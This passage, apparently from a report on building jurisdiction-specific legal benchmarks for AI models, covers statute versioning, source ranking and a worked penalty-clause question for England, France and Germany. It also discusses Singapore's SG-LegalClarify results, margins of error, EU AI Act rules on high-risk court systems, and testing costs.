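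| Local experts who grade answers or check the grader | Model graders do badly without local guidance |
| Some questions that leave out the country | Models tend to infer a country from the language |
| A separate score for each jurisdiction | An average can hide a weak result |

### The date of the law

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the law in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the court cited at least one provision that legislators had since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court. The paper also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Nine recorded which version of a statute the answer relied on, but none graded models on the version.

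In a 2014 Thai case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the relevant section of the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text to this case will therefore wrongly find for the sister, even though it cites the correct section number.

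Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect on 13 open models, with answers marked out of 10. Giving a model the current text of an amended section lowered its score by 0.25 points on average, and by 0.45 where the amendment had changed the rule. Amendments that changed only the wording had no effect. The loss was 0.79 for repealed sections. These averages are small, but for someone in the sister's position the outdated or premature text reverses the result. The problem did not show up in the usual citation score, which is based on the section number and not the version.

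Each question should state when the events happened, and the answer key should record the version of every provision it relies on. The test should also state the date when lawyers last checked the key.

### Local sources and their ranking

Question writers should start from a local statute, judgment or exam and invent the facts, so that the test covers issues an American question would not raise. A test that compares countries also needs matched facts, as in CrossLex, with a separate answer key for each country.

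Scoring the citations requires ranking sources, and the ranking differs even among common-law countries. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark for finding precedents in Singapore law, notes that only domestic precedents bind Singapore's courts and that foreign ones are merely persuasive. An English judgment can therefore support an answer about Singapore, but it should receive less credit than a Singapore judgment on the same point. It would normally receive no credit in an answer about German sales law.

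A simple scheme would give two points for the controlling authority, one for a supporting source and none for an irrelevant one. Invented sources and foreign sources presented as local law should have separate counts, because several good citations could hide a dangerous one in a single total. Reviewers should also add to the key any valid source a model finds that they missed, as happened with the US unemployment insurance questions.

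### A penalty clause in three countries

One complete question that combines these requirements concerns a penalty clause, which makes a party that breaks a contract pay a fixed sum. The question uses the law as of 1 November 2026.

*Facts.* A company agrees to sell another company a packaging machine for €400,000 and to deliver it by 1 June 2026. The seller must pay €5,000 for each day of delay. The parties negotiate every term individually, although the seller is much smaller and has no lawyer. Both know that the buyer can hire a replacement machine for €1,000 a day and has no other need for delivery on time. The contract puts the seller in default as soon as the deadline passes, without a reminder. The seller makes a scheduling mistake and delivers ten days late. The buyer accepts the machine, reserves its claim to the €50,000 and sues. Its only loss is €10,000 in hire charges. The seller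 asks the court to reduce the penalty.

*Question.* How much can the buyer recover, and on what authority?

The English version places both companies in England and names English law as the governing law. The French and German versions do the same for France and Germany. Placing both companies in one country also means that the UN sales convention does not apply.

| | England | France | Germany |
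|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Probably €10,000, as ordinary damages | The court can reduce the €50,000 and probably will, but not below the €10,000 loss | €50,000 |
| Main authority | *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), UK Supreme Court | Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code | Section 348 of the Commercial Code (HGB), which excludes section 343 of the Civil Code (BGB) |
| Reason | The sum is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in punctual delivery, so the clause is unenforceable | A judge may reduce a manifestly excessive penalty, even if nobody asks | Section 343 allows a court to reduce a disproportionately high penalty, but not one that a merchant promised in the course of business |
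| Likely wrong answer | The court reduces the penalty to €10,000 | The clause is void, so the buyer must prove its loss | The court reduces the penalty under section 343 |

The likely wrong answer for England gives the right amount but assumes that the court can reduce a penalty. English courts cannot do this, and the reasoning is closer to French law. The marking scheme should therefore award separate points for the amount, the reasoning and the authority. Another likely error is to ask only whether the sum was a genuine estimate of the buyer's loss, a test from *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915) that the Supreme Court replaced with a broader one in 2015.

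A model that searches only the German Civil Code will find section 343 but miss the exception in the Commercial Code. French and German law give different answers, although both countries have civil codes.

Several facts matter in only one country:

- The term about default is there for France, where a penalty normally falls due only after formal notice, unless the failure to perform is final.
- The buyer's reservation is there for Germany. Under section 341 of the Civil Code, a buyer who accepts late delivery without reserving the penalty loses it.
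- Individual negotiation also matters in Germany, because a court would probably strike out such a high daily rate in standard terms.
- The seller's lack of a lawyer matters in England, where courts presume that properly advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate.

The amount was the hardest fact to choose. It has to be high enough for an English court to refuse to enforce the clause, but not so high that a German court would intervene on other grounds. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that good faith, under section 242, limits even a merchant's penalty if it is extraordinarily disproportionate. Five times the known loss should meet both conditions, but lawyers could disagree. At least two lawyers in each country should answer the question independently before the developer adds it to the test. If lawyers from the same country disagree,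 the developer should change the amount or drop the question.

Small changes to the facts then test whether a model understands the rule. If the seller is a retired engineer selling a machine from a home workshop, section 348 no longer applies and the German court can reduce the penalty. The English and French answers stay much the same. A model that has only memorised that Germany enforces high penalties will get this version wrong.

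### Questions with something missing

Some questions should leave out a fact that decides the answer, such as the country, but the wording must not reveal that anything is missing. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian law, gives its question writers a similar instruction. One of its examples of bad wording asks which critical fact is missing. The corrected version asks whether a minister's direction is valid and enforceable against a man called Arthur.

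The penalty question needs a version that names no country. A good response would ask which law governs the contract, or give an answer and state which country it covers, as Wang and Suresh recommend. Another version could name Germany but leave out whether the seller is a business. The scoring must also count unnecessary questions, because a model that always asked for more information would score perfectly on the incomplete versions.

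### Singapore's benchmark

Singapore has put much of this design into practice. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, agreed in April 2026 to work with Scale AI, a US company that evaluates models, focusing first on a large benchmark for Singapore law. Scale AI (2026) announced the partnership in July. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presented the resulting benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, on 12 November.

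Legal professionals with expertise in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas, including criminal, employment, property and family law. Of these, 760 leave out information that decides the answer, and each has a second version that includes the missing facts, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. In one example, a driver asks about the penalty for speeding on an expressway, which depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. Models can put questions to a simulated user before answering.

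Three model graders marked the answers against 12,546 criteria written by experts. Scale AI and IMDA chose the panel by comparing its marks with those of human experts. They tested 19 models, with and without web search.

| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory criteria met, average of 19 models | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Mandatory criteria met, best model | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Incomplete scenarios in which the model asked nothing | about 39% | not given |
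| Rule-recall criteria met | not given | 56.5% |

Models also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. When facts were missing, they asked about only 39% of the relevant ones on average. Even in the trials with search where a model asked about every missing fact, it reached the correct conclusion in only 55.6%, was wrong in 32.1%, and gave no conclusion in 12.3%. These trials probably include more of the easier questions, which have only one or two missing facts, so 55.6% may overstate the models' accuracy.

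The low score on recalling rules, even with search, is a reason to test local knowledge directly. Singapore is a common-law country whose courts work in English, so it should be one of the easier jurisdictions for a model trained largely on English and American text. But the results do not show how much harder a civil-law country would be.

The announcement does not name the best model or the weakest area of law, so a Singapore law firm cannot yet use it to choose a product. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that countries need them. Sehwag says the company plans to release part of the benchmark, which would let outsiders check the questions and the grading.

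### Baselines and graders

Developers should report the score for always giving the most common answer. For tests built from court decisions, they should add a keyword scan and a masked version.

Multiple-choice questions also need to be tested by giving a model the answer options without the question. Ovcharov reports from earlier work that models can answer legal multiple-choice exams from the options alone. Removing the questions that one model answers this way does not prevent the next model from answering others the same way. Local lawyers can reduce the problem by making each wrong option correct under another country's law or under slightly different facts, as in the penalty question.

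If a model grades the answers, local experts should check its marks on a sample before it grades the rest. They should also re-mark the leading models' answers themselves.

### Averages and margins of error

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions on three countries and two models take it. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 600 | 90% | 84% |
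| France | 300 | 85% | 84% |
| Germany | 100 | 55% | 84% |
| **All questions pooled** | 1,000 | **85%** | **84%** |

Model A answers 540 + 255 + 55 = 850 questions correctly and Model B answers 840. Model A ranks first, but it gets almost half of the German questions wrong, so the firm in Munich should choose Model B.

Giving each country equal weight would lower Model A's average to 76.7% and put Model B ahead. Equal weighting helps less when a benchmark covers more jurisdictions, because each one has less effect on the average. A model that scores 90% in 19 jurisdictions and 20% in the twentieth still averages 86.5%.

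Separate scores rest on fewer questions, which makes each one less precise. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model scores 80% on 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 points either way. The model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is plausibly between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes about four times as many questions, so a margin of 4 points requires nearly 400 for each jurisdiction.

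The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 100 questions consist of 20 cases with five questions each, a single error about a case may make all five answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers on the same case, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.73, to about 14 points. Twenty more cases would therefore narrow the margin more than another five questions on each existing case.

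### What the EU requires of AI in courts

The EU's AI Act regulates some legal AI as "high-risk". Point 8(a) of Annex III (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

In the European Commission's examples, a system is high-risk if it drafts judgments, decides which precedents fit the facts of a case, or drafts small claims decisions from templates and case data. A chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and required documents is not high-risk, nor is a tool that transcribes hearings. A Munich law firm's contract assistant would normally fall outside point 8(a) too, because no judicial authority uses it.

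Article 10 sets standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Paragraph 4, quoted in *Article 10 data and data governance*, requires data sets to take into account features particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate. The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose".

The intended purpose of a system that drafts judgments in Munich is to apply the law in force in Germany, so a provider probably could not meet the requirement with American bar questions alone. Article 10(4) therefore supports the case for local testing, but it does not prescribe a national benchmark, a minimum score or separate results for each country.

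These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

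One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Court authorities that buy a system before December 2027 could themselves require local testing in the contract.

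### Who pays for the questions

Expert time is the largest cost. If writing and checking one question took three hours of lawyers' time at €150 an hour, a 400-question test would cost €180,000. Marking would add about 133 hours per model if two examiners each spent ten minutes on every answer, which is why most developers use model graders for most of the marking.

The test would cost about the same in a large country as in a small one, since the margin of error depends on the number of questions, not the population. At these assumed prices, it would cost about 0.2 cents per resident in Germany and 45 cents in Iceland. Small jurisdictions could share software, neutral facts and grading methods with their neighbours, or adapt questions from their own professional exams. They could also start with one area of law that affects many people, such as housing, and accept a wider margin of error.

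The law can change after the test is written, so somebody has to monitor the cited provisions and retire or rewrite the affected questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the citations in part of their earlier Thai benchmark were out of date after two years, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. On a test of 400 questions with one citation each, that would affect about nine questions, and nine wrong answer keys could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

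Keeping the questions secret protects them from contamination but also hides mistakes. Outsiders found the gaps in a US government answer key only because they could see it. *NitiBench+* offers a sensible compromise. It uses 500 hidden questions for its public ranking and releases a separate set with the same structure. Researchers can check the released set for errors, and a large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would suggest contamination. Testing a company's online model still sends the company every hidden question, so the testing agreement should bar the company from keeping the questions or training on them.

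### Testing with the law supplied

A proposal that would take less work is to supply the relevant legal texts and test how well models apply them, as in the bar exam's performance test, instead of testing what models remember. Retrieval can provide these texts in practice, and a model that applies unfamiliar rules well might do so for any country. One set of invented rules could then serve many jurisdictions, and it would not go out of date or appear in old training data.

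Some evidence supports using a common framework across countries. Guha and colleagues found that the American scheme of issue, rule, application and conclusion extended easily to the LegalBench tasks on foreign law, and SG-LegalClarify grades answers on nearly the same four steps. But even if one framework can describe answers in any country, a model's score in one country may not predict its score in another.

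The proposal's main weakness is that somebody has to choose which texts the model receives. In the German penalty case, a model that receives only section 343 will probably reduce the €50,000, and its reasoning will look sound. If the examiner also supplies section 348 of the Commercial Code, they have already done the hardest part of the work by selecting it.

A test can address this by sometimes leaving out statutes the model needs. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Korean law, gives models all the necessary statutes in 49 questions, only some of them in 107 and an unsuitable one in 123. The model has to decide whether it needs another statute and, if so, which. This is closer to legal research, but the 279 questions come from only 22 consultations, so the results will be less precise than they would be with 279 independent questions.

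Supplying the texts also does not stop a model from relying on a more familiar rule, as the experiments with minority American rules showed. And a statute alone may mislead where courts have qualified it. Section 348, for example, does not mention that good faith can still limit a merchant's penalty.

*NitiBench+* avoids choosing between the two approaches by testing 33 models in three ways: from memory, with the sections the court applied, and with a tool for searching the law then in force. A model that does well only when given the court's sections needs better research tools, while one that fails even with them has trouble applying the law. Without search, only five of the open models recalled any Thai law. With it, 27 models improved and six got worse. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 with the search tool, and the best open model scored 6.39.

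A jurisdiction with little money could supply the legal text with most of its questions and reserve its lawyers' time for a smaller set in which the model must find the law itself. The two scores should stay separate, because people who ask a chatbot about a contract penalty rarely know which section to paste into the question.
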